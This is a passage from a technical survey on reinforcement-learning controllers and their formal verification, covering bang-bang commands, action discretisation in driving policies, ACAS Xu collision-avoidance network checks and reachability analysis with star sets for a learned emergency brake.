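where f describes the motion without any command and g describes how strongly the command a acts on each part of the state. The controller maximises a reward r(s) minus a cost c(a) for the command, added up over time. Pontryagin's maximum principle reduces this to a choice at each moment. It uses a vector p, which gives the extra future reward that a small increase in each state variable would bring. The best command maximises

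$$H=r(s)-c(a)+p^{\top}\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big)$$

Only two terms contain a, so the controller has to maximise ka − c(a), where k = pᵀg(s) is the benefit of raising the command slightly. Seyde and colleagues work through three cost functions c(a), and the numbers below follow from their formulas.

| Cost of the command | Best command | k = 0.6 | k = 1.4 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The limit with the same sign as k | 1 | 1 | 1 |
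| Absolute value of a | 0 if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise the limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of a | k/2, cut off at −1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

With no penalty, ka is a straight line, so its maximum over an interval is at one end. An absolute-value penalty bends the line at zero, so the maximum can also be there. A squared penalty turns the line into a curve that can peak anywhere in the interval, so graded commands become worthwhile.

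The same pattern appears with the car from the first section, which is 40 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. It could brake steadily at 5 m/s² for 4 seconds, or coast for 0.75 seconds and then brake fully, at 8 m/s², for 2.5 seconds. The late stop takes less time, so it scores higher if the reward depends only on saving time. An absolute-value penalty is 20 for both (5 × 4 and 8 × 2.5), because both remove 20 m/s of speed. A squared penalty is 100 for steady braking and 160 for late braking.

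In an actor-critic method such as DDPG, the critic's slope ∇ₐQ plays the same role in training as k. As long as that slope has the same sign across the whole range, every update pushes the actor further towards the limit. This probably explains the switching in the early MonoRace policy, since nothing in the reward discouraged it.

The derivation assumes that the command enters the equations linearly. This is roughly true of a brake, and it holds for steering if the command is the tangent of the wheel angle. The derivation also treats time as continuous, an approximation that Seyde and colleagues found accurate enough for their short time steps.

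A more important exception is when k stays at zero for a while, because the rule then doesn't determine the command. This often happens on the road. A car in the middle of a straight lane at the right speed gains nothing by steering either way, so the best command is to hold the wheel straight. A two-level controller can only approximate this by switching rapidly between left and right, which control engineers call chattering. The theory therefore predicts extreme commands for swinging up a pole or racing to a gate, but not for cruising along a motorway.

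### Separate bins for each command

Dividing each command into bins gives a policy intermediate values, and scoring each command's bins separately keeps the network small (44 outputs for the racing drone instead of 14,641). With K levels and N commands, the count falls from K to the power N to K times N. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting policy as a product:

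$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$$

In a given state, the policy draws each command independently. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle either by steering hard without braking or by braking hard in a straight line. A policy that favours neither manoeuvre should try each half the time. With independent draws, it steers and brakes hard together in a quarter of its attempts and does neither in another quarter.

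The loss occurs mostly during exploration. One network computes all the probabilities from the same state, so once the policy has converged on a manoeuvre, the most likely steering command and the most likely braking command can be compatible. A standard Gaussian policy also samples its commands independently, so bins are no worse in this respect.

Q-learning with separate scores has a more lasting problem. In the decoupled Q-networks that Zhu and colleagues describe, the value of a joint command is a linear combination of one score per command, so hard braking changes the value by the same amount whatever the steering angle. On a slippery bend, braking may be right with straight wheels and wrong with turned ones, and no set of scores can represent that difference.

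Bins also discard the order of the commands. An ordinary classifier treats 10 and 20 per cent thrust as no more related than 10 and 90, so the network has to learn separately that neighbouring commands have similar effects. More bins also make the training updates noisier. Zhu and colleagues restore the order by computing all of a command's bin probabilities from a single number, using a Poisson distribution, which has one peak and falls away on both sides. The drone would then need only four outputs, as it does with a continuous actor. On simulated robots, this method learned faster and reached higher rewards than the alternatives they tested, especially on the humanoid. However, a distribution with one peak cannot give equal weight to passing an obstacle on the left and on the right while giving little weight to driving into it, as plain bins can.

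### How driving policies encode their commands

Road-driving policies can choose commands from a finite list or output real values. An early approach left fine control to conventional software. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a deep Q-network makes the driving decisions and standard feedback controllers carry them out.

The largest recent system controls the car directly with only 12 commands. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of the policy drove all the vehicles for a total of 1.6 billion km. Each command sets the *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, by combining one of four values along the road (−15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³) with one of three across it (−4, 0 or 4 m/s³). The simulator adds up the jerk over time to get the acceleration,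 and derives the steering angle from the sideways acceleration.

Because the effects of successive jerk commands add up, a few commands can produce many different accelerations. One training step lasts 0.3 seconds, so a jerk of 4 m/s³ raises the acceleration by 1.2 m/s², and a jerk of −15 m/s³ lowers it by 4.5 m/s². A car at constant speed can reach 4.5 m/s² of braking in one step and the limit of 5 m/s² in two. Limits on the steering angle and how fast it can change smooth the steering further.

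With only 12 commands, the acceleration can skip over zero. A car that brakes for one step and then eases off, for example, would pass through −4.5, −3.3, −2.1, −0.9 and +0.3 m/s². Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the acceleration to exactly zero whenever it would change sign. They found that this makes it easier for the policy to wait in place or hold a constant speed, and that it gives smoother trajectories. It also delays some emergency stops by one step. If the car is accelerating at 1.2 m/s² and the policy picks the hardest braking command, the acceleration first drops to zero, and braking starts on the next step. At 20 m/s the car travels 6 m in that time. Even so, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in the simulator, so 12 commands can be enough for competent driving there.

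Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with the aim of eventually running them on a real car. Their policies choose the acceleration and steering angle themselves, from 7 acceleration values and 13 steering angles, for 91 combinations. The simulator's default steering list contained only sharp angles, and early policies struggled to keep the car aligned with the road. Replacing some of the sharpest angles with smaller ones gave the policy finer control. The new list has 0 degrees, plus 2, 5, 10, 19, 29 and 38 degrees in each direction.

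Even 2 degrees of steering is coarse at speed. In a simple model, a car with 2.7 m between its axles follows a circle of radius 77 m when steered at 2 degrees. On a gentle bend of radius 200 m, a driver would hold about 0.8 degrees. A policy limited to this list has to alternate, steering 2 degrees for about two steps in every five and going straight for the rest. Jerk commands avoid this problem because the steering angle carries over from one step to the next.

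The Tartu policies scored far below Gigaflow's on the CARLA driving benchmark, but Sisask and colleagues attribute much of the gap to traffic lights, stop signs and unfamiliar roads. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which type of command works better.

A policy can also output a path. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), a teacher policy learns by reinforcement to choose among Gigaflow's 12 jerk commands. A student network that receives images then learns to imitate the teacher's driving, but it outputs real numbers that give a series of future positions and headings. A conventional controller turns this path into commands, applies only the first and waits for a new path. Rowe and colleagues chose this output because it matches the format of other planners that work from camera images.

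Cruise controllers more often use real values directly. In *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024) trained one to smooth stop-and-go traffic and ran it on four Toyota RAV4s on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. The controller receives the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and outputs an acceleration between −3.0 and 1.5 m/s². They chose inputs and outputs that the car's sensors and controls could handle. The car accepts a target speed instead of an acceleration, so they send the car its current speed plus 0.6 times the acceleration, with 0.6 fitted to the car's delayed response.

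Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, later prepared two types of policy for a test with 100 vehicles on the same road. One type commanded acceleration, and the other worked through the car's adaptive cruise control. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), which also addresses stop-and-go traffic, the command is a single number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle).

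### What abrupt commands cost

The drones' overheated motors are direct evidence of damage, but the best measurements on the road concern fuel. Jang and colleagues describe an experiment in which 21 people drove around a circular track until stop-and-go waves formed. One car then switched to FollowerStopper, a hand-written controller designed to hold a steady speed. The variance of the cars' speeds fell by 50 to 80 per cent and their fuel consumption by 20 to 40 per cent. The experiment shows how uneven speed across a line of cars affects fuel use. It does not isolate the effect of switching between commands, because a controller could switch many times a second and still hold a fairly steady speed.

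The learned cruise controller shows similar gains, mostly in simulation. When it followed replayed recordings of motorway drives, it cut its own car's fuel use by 16 per cent and the average fuel use of the simulated vehicles in the group by 10 per cent. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) found savings of over 15 per cent on simulated drives with many stop-and-go waves, with only 4 per cent of the vehicles automated.

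Passenger comfort is harder to measure in a simulator, so designers use limits on acceleration and jerk as a substitute. The form of the penalty affects which commands the policy uses.

- **Squared penalties.** The reward of the four-car cruise controller subtracts 0.002 times the square of the acceleration. This comes to 0.018 at the hardest braking, compared with 2 for a gap that is too short or too long. The squared term favours graded commands, though its small weight leaves much of the smoothing to the separate charge for fuel.
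- **Threshold penalties.** Gigaflow's reward penalises acceleration and jerk above comfortable limits, with a weight that varies from car to car. Sisask and colleagues subtract up to 0.01 for every step above 3 m/s², so 2.5 seconds of harsh driving can cancel the 0.25 reward for reaching a waypoint.
- **Penalties on change.** Seyde and colleagues tested a penalty similar to the drone teams' and gave the policy its previous command as an extra input.

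The derivation implies that a threshold penalty does not restore graded commands. Below the threshold there is no penalty, so the expression is still linear in the command and its maximum is at the threshold. Above the threshold the penalty is constant, so the maximum is at the physical limit. The best controller then uses a few levels, such as 3 m/s² for ordinary braking and full force for emergencies. A short list of accelerations loses little under such a reward if it contains values close to those levels. In the Tartu list, 2.67 m/s² is just below the threshold and 4 m/s² is the maximum.

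For discrete-action agents, *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) measures abruptness as the share of steps on which the command changes. This works when the commands are separate manoeuvres, but it can mislead when they are ordered values, such as steering angles, because a change from 0 to 2 degrees counts as much as one from full left to full right.

Penalties also make learning harder. Seyde and colleagues tried tasks that give a reward only near success, and added a penalty on the square of the command. The Gaussian policies learned to do almost nothing and earned no reward, because small commands reduced the penalty but never led to a success. The two-level policies solved the tasks, since every command they could give received the full penalty. On the four-legged robot, penalties made the movement smoother but lowered its performance on the original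 task and made it only slightly more robust. Lichtlé and colleagues faced a related problem with their cruise controller. A stopped car uses the least fuel, so the reward needs the penalty on large gaps to keep the car moving.

### Choosing a command list with the proof in mind

Using a finite list of commands is thus partly a design decision, and an engineer can estimate how much it would reduce performance before committing to it. One method, suggested by the imitation experiment, is to train a policy with graded commands, train a second policy to copy it using a short list of commands, and compare how well they perform. On a vehicle, the comparison should include wear, comfort and the frequency of near misses as well as reward.

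The effect of two-level commands can differ between the brake and the steering of the same car. A brake that is either off or fully on, updated ten times a second, can average 5 m/s² by braking in five steps out of eight. The speed would stay within about 1 m/s of the smooth profile, and a somewhat larger safety margin could cover that difference. The main drawback is discomfort, because passengers would feel jolts of 8 m/s² several times a second. Two-level steering is dangerous in itself. At 50 km/h, a wheel angle of 38 degrees would require a sideways acceleration of about 56 m/s², more than five times what ordinary tyres can supply. The car would slide, with little grip left for braking.

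When the list of commands is acceptable, the verifier can compute the vehicle's next movement under every possible command. With jerk commands, a rule such as "brake at 5.8 m/s² or more" can't be checked from the network's output alone, because braking also depends on the current acceleration. The verifier has to include that acceleration and the steering angle in the vehicle's state, and account for Gigaflow's jump to zero. A penalty on changes in command has a similar effect if the policy receives its previous command as an input.

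Real-valued outputs do not guarantee an easier proof either. Suppose the braking policy has learned the late stop and computes

$$a=4\big(1+\tanh(50\,(25-d))\big)$$

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. This is a continuous policy, but between 25.1 m and 24.9 m its output rises from almost 0 to almost 8 m/s². For any region that includes both distances, even an exact calculation of the output range gives nearly the whole range of the brake. The verifier then has to split the region finely around 25 m, much as it would for a discrete-action agent that switched there.

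A squared penalty or a penalty on change would probably make the transition more gradual. But training applies the penalty only in states the car visits, and a steep transition in a rare state may have little effect on the average reward. The verifier still has to check how steeply the trained network's output changes in such states.

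## Aircraft collision avoidance with five possible commands

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, can issue only five commands, all about turning. An early version that uses neural networks has become one of the most popular test cases for network verification. Having so few commands made it possible to check the system's safety very thoroughly. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to search the system's whole operating range for collisions and usually found one within a minute.

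The system receives seven inputs: the distance ρ between its own aircraft and an intruder, the bearing θ of the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, the two aircraft's speeds, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous command. The five commands, or advisories, are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

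### Networks that copy a table

For ACAS Xu, engineers modelled encounters as a decision process with known probabilities and computed a score for each advisory by dynamic programming. The networks therefore did not learn by deep reinforcement learning. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes this calculation for a simpler system that issues climb and descent advisories. Every score starts at zero. The algorithm then repeatedly replaces each score with the immediate reward plus the best score available one step later, averaged over the possible next states. Q-learning aims for the same scores but learns them from experience instead of computing them from a known model.

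The resulting table of scores is too large to store on an aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being reduced by a factor of about 180, the ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory. Engineers therefore used ordinary supervised learning to train networks to reproduce the table's scores. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six layers of 50 ReLU units, followed by five outputs. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

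A finished network has the same form as a deep Q-network, with one score per command, except that the system chooses the command with the lowest score. A verifier would treat a deep Q-network of the same size the same way. The case is less informative about training, because these networks learned from a table that covers the whole range of encounters, whereas a deep Q-network learns only from the states it visits.

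### Checking the order of the scores

The first checks on these networks were open-loop. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties and built a tool, also called Reluplex, to test them. Their property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the own aircraft, and requires that the network does not answer "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input region is

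$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960$$

A counterexample is any input in this region for which "clear of conflict" (COC) has the lowest score:

$$y_{\text{COC}}\le y_{\text{WL}},\quad y_{\text{COC}}\le y_{\text{WR}},\quad y_{\text{COC}}\le y_{\text{SL}},\quad y_{\text{COC}}\le y_{\text{SR}}$$

The subscripts W and S stand for weak and strong, and L and R for left and right.

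The first section's query about a robot with an obstacle straight ahead has the same form, except that the robot takes the command with the highest score rather than the lowest. Ruling out one forbidden command takes one query, with two inequalities for the robot and four for the aircraft. Proving that the network always picks a particular command takes more work. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. It fails if any of the other four scores is lower, so the verifier must rule out four cases.

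Reluplex represents a network as a list of linear equations plus 300 rules of the form f = max(0, b), one for each ReLU unit. It starts with values that may break some of the rules and repairs the violations one at a time, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. If a unit has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where b is negative and f is zero, and another where f equals b, so that the unit is linear in each case. Splitting on every unit would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, but each split also tightens the bounds on other units, so Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about a tenth of the units.

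Property 3 held on all 42 networks it applied to, and the checks took 28,156 seconds in total, or about 11 minutes per network. The check of Property 7, which covers almost every possible encounter, timed out. Property 8 failed. The counterexample showed that the network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to fix this by retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

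A property that holds may also offer little protection. In the region for property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they come within 500 ft in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the own aircraft sideways by only about 12 ft in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near collision is unavoidable whatever command the network outputs. The check can catch gross errors in the scores, but it does not show that the aircraft can avoid a collision.

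### Newer tools and their timings

Open-loop verification has become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists ACAS Xu among the benchmarks, with 186 queries, each with a 116-second limit. The best tools now use graphics processors to propagate bounds through the network, and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. The winner, α,β-CROWN, resolved 3,164 queries in the competition's main track.

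Verification tools can also give wrong answers. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle make a result wrong. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. For a real aircraft, it would make sense to check the results with a second, independent tool.

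The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares tools on ACAS Xu and three standard reinforcement learning tasks, using only discrete-action policies and open-loop queries about sensor noise. Many tools took similar times on ACAS Xu but differed much more on the other policies, so a good result on ACAS Xu is weak evidence that a tool will work well on a different controller.

The survey also reports how long it took to map the inputs that lead to an unsafe command. The percentages show how much of the unsafe region each method found.

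| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 12.8 s (90.8%) | 0.65 s (90.5%) | 0.3 s (90.5%) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 32.4 s (75.5%) | 2 s (76.5%) | 4.5 s (76.8%) |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 85.4 s (75.1%) | 12.2 s (76.5%) | 59 s (75.6%) |
| Steering an aircraft into formation | 656 s (78.7%) | 260 s (85.0%) | 66 s (90.1%) |

The first task is the aircraft benchmark for which an exact map took 6,352 seconds to compute. PREMAP's maps had no error. The two faster methods give only probabilistic guarantees, and their maps had errors of up to 0.5 per cent. That may be accurate enough to decide where to retrain a policy, but a proof of safety would need a stricter guarantee.

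### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran studied whether, in closed loop, two aircraft that start out of range of each other can still collide. Aircraft are out of range when they are more than 60,760 ft (about 18.5 km) apart, and they count as colliding if they come within 500 ft horizontally when τ is zero. The own aircraft may fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s.

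The assumptions favour the controller. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The system issues a new advisory once a second, and the advisory "clear of conflict" means flying straight.

Each advisory therefore fixes the turn rate c for one second. If the own aircraft is at (x, y) with velocity (vₓ, v_y), its state one second later is

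$$\begin{aligned}x'&=x+\tfrac{\sin c}{c}\,v_x-\tfrac{1-\cos c}{c}\,v_y, & v_x'&=\cos c\;v_x-\sin c\;v_y\\[2pt] y'&=y+\tfrac{1-\cos c}{c}\,v_x+\tfrac{\sin c}{c}\,v_y, & v_y'&=\sin c\;v_x+\cos c\;v_y\end{aligned}$$

with c in radians per second. (When the aircraft flies straight, the two fractions become 1 and 0.) For example, an aircraft flying east at 200 ft/s that turns strongly right ends up 199.9 ft further east and 5.2 ft further south, with its heading changed by 3 degrees.

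Once the advisory is known, every coefficient in these equations is fixed, so the map is linear and reversing it gives the exact state one second earlier. The map also turns any flat-sided set of states into another flat-sided set without adding extraneous states, so the over-approximation errors that usually build up from step to step do not arise here.

This part of the method requires a finite list of commands. If a policy could choose any turn rate between −3 and 3 degrees per second, c would be another unknown multiplied by the velocity. The set of possible earlier states would then generally have curved sides, which the method could not represent exactly.

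The search works as follows.

1. Divide all collision states into cells. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can sit at the origin, flying east. With cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 positions, 11 own speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings. Each combination has five possible last advisories, and the vertical separation is either zero throughout or shrinking, which gives 1,267,200 partitions in total.
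2. Take one partition and run the motion backwards for one second under its last advisory.
3. Consider each of the five advisories that could have come before, since the previous advisory determines which network was in use. Run that network on the earlier states, and keep the states for which it outputs the advisory assumed in the backward step.
4. If one of the kept states is out of range, there is a path from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise, run the kept states back by another second.
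5. If no states are left, no valid start leads to that partition.

The network cannot be run on every earlier state, because there are infinitely many. A tool like Reluplex could analyze them all at once, but Bak and Tran change the controller instead. Before each decision, the modified controller rounds the relative position, the heading and the speeds to the values for a cell. Every state in a cell then leads to the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once per cell. The size and type of the network hardly matter, since the search uses only its outputs. The number of cells multiplies with every additional input, so the approach suits a handful of inputs but would be impractical for camera images.

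Rounding would also restrict a continuous-action agent to finitely many outputs. But each cell could have its own turn rate, so the search could not start with five known maps. It would have to try the turn rate of every cell the aircraft might have come from.

### The collisions it found

A collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original one. Bak and Tran therefore take a starting state from each unsafe path and simulate the encounter with the unrounded networks. If the aircraft miss each other, they repeat the search with smaller cells. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original.

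Over the full operating range, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the original system. In one, the intruder approaches at 1,113 ft/s and the own aircraft flies at 140 ft/s. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 309 ft of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

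Another encounter is more worrying because the system causes the collision. The intruder comes from behind at 1,100 ft/s while the own aircraft flies at 114 ft/s. If the own aircraft flew straight, the intruder would pass about 4,300 ft away. But the network advises a weak right turn when the intruder is 54,540 ft away, and the system keeps the aircraft turning until the two are 254 ft apart. One of the five commands, "clear of conflict", would have prevented this by keeping the aircraft flying straight. The fault was therefore in the choice of command, and a policy with continuous actions could have made the same mistake.

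The network that advised this first turn had passed several open-loop checks, including property 6, which took Reluplex about 50 hours to prove. Katz and colleagues describe this property as requiring "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away, but the formal version covers only intruders whose relative heading is within 0.005 radians of directly opposite, less than a thousandth of all headings. The encounter meets every other condition of the property, but its relative heading is −17 degrees. Passing the checks did not make the aircraft safe, partly because they covered so few situations and partly because none of them followed the aircraft through a whole encounter.

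Bak and Tran think a jump in one of the network's inputs probably caused a third collision. With an intruder at only 390 ft/s, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the bearing passes directly behind the aircraft and its value jumps from −π to π. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in networks for a simplified version of the system, and suggest using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs instead. The problem would affect a continuous-action agent just as much, because it comes from the inputs.

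Ordinary simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Earlier developers had tested the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when their vertical separation was shrinking, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs.

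| Vertical separation | Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | Fastest found by backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Shrinking | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated near collisions with and without the system. A system can lower that number and still cause some collisions, as happened with the intruder that approached from behind.

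### What the proof covers

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the own aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With cells of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, the search checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, and none of them led back to a valid start. This proves that the closed-loop system is safe within that speed range for every permitted intruder speed and direction. The exhaustive search was feasible largely because the list of commands is finite, but the controller was still unsafe at lower speeds.

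The proof applies to the rounded system, so the original networks could still cause a collision at these speeds. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at a combined 2,400 ft/s can cross the 1,000 ft collision zone between checks. The search would catch many such encounters from slightly different starting positions, but the proof does not guarantee this.

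For own speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the search did find a collision in the original system, at 964 ft/s. The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when τ reaches zero, just inside the 500 ft limit. Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds as the sixth value of τ for which the networks were trained, but Bak and Tran list 50, and their simulation switches networks accordingly. Because the margin is only 1.5 ft, this discrepancy could change the result. It does not affect the other three collisions described here, because τ is zero throughout.

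An aircraft's software could include the rounding step, and the proof would then apply to the controller actually in use. This controller would again behave like a large lookup table, but it would need only as much memory as the networks. Rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse.

Christensen and colleagues also combine networks with a table, but they aim to choose exactly the same advisory as the original scores. They run each network at every grid point of a simplified system and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. For the horizontal version, this means 53,792 points for each of 40 networks. The combined system agrees with the original score table at the grid points, though not necessarily between them. Because the command list is finite, two advisories either match or don't, whereas comparing real-valued commands would require a tolerance. But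 a faithful copy also reproduces any mistakes in the original table, and Bak and Tran did not establish whether the collisions came from that table or from its compression.

Closed-loop safety can also be proved without rounding the inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states of their vertical system into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find which of nine advisories the networks could give in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 processor-hours. They then followed the possible states forwards in time to prove that the aircraft avoids a level-flying intruder, even if the pilot's acceleration varies within set limits.

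That guarantee no longer held when the pilot could react up to three seconds late. The aircraft could climb when it should descend, receive a reversed advisory, and then start following the old one. Limiting the system to one reversal of direction restored the guarantee.

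## Emergency braking: following a range of commands through time

The backward search for aircraft collisions relied on five fixed turn rates. A learned brake can give a different command at every speed and distance, so a closed-loop analysis has to track ranges of states and commands together. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) did this for an emergency brake trained with DDPG.

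### The car and its learned brake

A car in the driving simulator CARLA approaches a stationary vehicle. The actor, a network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units, receives the distance d and the speed v and outputs a braking force between 0 and 1. Each of the 1,000 training episodes started about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h (25 to 27.8 m/s). The reward is zero while the car is moving. The penalty for a collision is proportional to the impact, and the penalty for stopping more than 5 m short is 20 points plus 1.6 for each extra metre. In one test of the trained controller, the car started 97.3 m away at 25.55 m/s and stopped 1.88 m from the obstacle after 8.5 seconds, an average deceleration of about 3 m/s².

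For the proof, Tran and colleagues replaced the simulator with a linear model that advances in steps of 1/15 s:

$$d_{k+1}=d_k-\Delta t\,v_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+\Delta t\,u_k$$

Here u is the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. Because the actor outputs a force, another trained network, with 80 neurons, converts the force and the speed into an acceleration. At each step, the speed is therefore an input to the actor, the conversion network and the equation for the next speed.

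The safety condition uses the *time to collision*, which is the time until impact if the car keeps its present acceleration. It has to stay above the time that full braking would need to stop the car, about v/12.5 seconds. Tran and colleagues work with the inverse, which avoids dividing by zero when the car has stopped:

$$\mathrm{TTC}^{-1}=\begin{cases}v/d & \text{if } u=0\\[2pt] \dfrac{-u}{v-\sqrt{v^2+2ud}} & \text{if } u\neq0 \text{ and } v^2+2ud\ge0\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if the car will stop before the obstacle}\end{cases}$$

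This has to stay below 12.5/v. At 25 m/s, full braking stops the car in 2 seconds and 25 m, but a car coasting at that speed needs more than 50 m to meet the condition, so the condition is stricter than having room to stop. A deceleration of 12.5 m/s² fits the simulated car but exceeds what ordinary tyres can supply, so these numbers would not apply to a real car.

### A true range that shrinks and a computed range that grows

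A smaller example shows why this analysis is difficult. Suppose a car starts at a speed between 9 and 11 m/s, and in each one-second step the controller's braking reduces the speed v by 0.4v. The next speed is v − 0.4v = 0.6v, so the true range shrinks to 5.4–6.6 m/s after one step and 3.24–3.96 m/s after two.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to follow sets, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Speeds from 9 to 11 m/s give braking commands from 3.6 to 4.4 m/s². The calculated next speed then ranges from 9 − 4.4 = 4.6 m/s to 11 − 3.6 = 7.4 m/s. The lower limit pairs the lowest speed with the strongest braking, but a car at 9 m/s brakes at only 3.6 m/s². This mismatch occurs because interval arithmetic doesn't track how braking depends on speed.

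| | True range (width) | Plain intervals (width) | Command within 0.1 of 0.4v (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 to 11 (2) | 9 to 11 (2) | 9 to 11 (2) |
| After 1 step | 5.4 to 6.6 (1.2) | 4.6 to 7.4 (2.8) | 5.3 to 6.7 (1.4) |
| After 2 steps | 3.24 to 3.96 (0.72) | 1.64 to 5.56 (3.92) | 3.08 to 4.12 (1.04) |

The computed width grows by a factor of 1.4 at each step, while the true width shrinks to 0.6 times its previous value. After ten steps the interval calculation would give a width of 58 m/s, although the cars' speeds differ by only about 1 cm/s. Cutting the starting range into ten slices only delays the problem, because each slice grows by the same factor and is as wide as the original range after about seven steps.

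### Keeping the command tied to the speed

Writing the command as a formula in the speed, instead of as a separate range, fixes this problem. A neural network rarely follows a straight line exactly, but a tool might prove that its command always lies within 0.1 of 0.4v. The next speed is then 0.6v plus or minus 0.1, which gives the last column of the table. The speed range is 1.4 wide after one step and eventually settles at a width of 0.5, because each step removes 40 per cent of the old width and adds 0.2.

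Tools track the dependence between speed and command with shared variables. If the starting speed is 10 + α, with α between −1 and 1, the exact command is 4 + 0.4α, and subtracting it gives a next speed of 6 + 0.6α. Interval arithmetic in effect gives the command its own variable, 4 + 0.4β, so the next speed becomes 6 + α − 0.4β, and the α and β terms cannot cancel.

A *star set*, the representation that Tran and colleagues use, extends this to many dimensions. It has a centre c, direction vectors g, and linear constraints on the variables that multiply them:

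$$x=c+\alpha_1g_1+\dots+\alpha_mg_m,\qquad P\alpha\le q$$

A layer's weighted sums and the car's equations change c and the vectors but not the variables or constraints. A ReLU unit splits the star in two if its input can be either positive or negative. For example, if the controller braked at 3 + max(0, v − 10), one star would have α ≥ 0 and the command 3 + α, which gives a next speed of exactly 7 m/s. The other would have α < 0 and the command 3, which gives speeds from 6 to 7 m/s. Each star keeps the constraint that produced it, so the analysis applies each command only to speeds that could have caused it.

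A *zonotope* is a star whose variables each range from −1 to 1 with no other constraints. The repaired example, 6 + 0.6α − 0.1β, is a zonotope in which β stands for the error. Zonotopes take little computation, but they cannot represent the cut at a ReLU exactly, so tools cover the bend with a sloping line and an error term.

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the shared variables plus an error interval, which helps when the command is a nonlinear function of speed. If the controller braked at 0.04v², the command would be 4 + 0.8α + 0.04α². A linear bound has to treat the squared term as an error of up to 0.02 either way, whereas a Taylor model can keep the term itself. *Polynomial zonotopes* do something similar in many dimensions by attaching direction vectors to powers and products of the shared variables.

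### What the braking analysis proved

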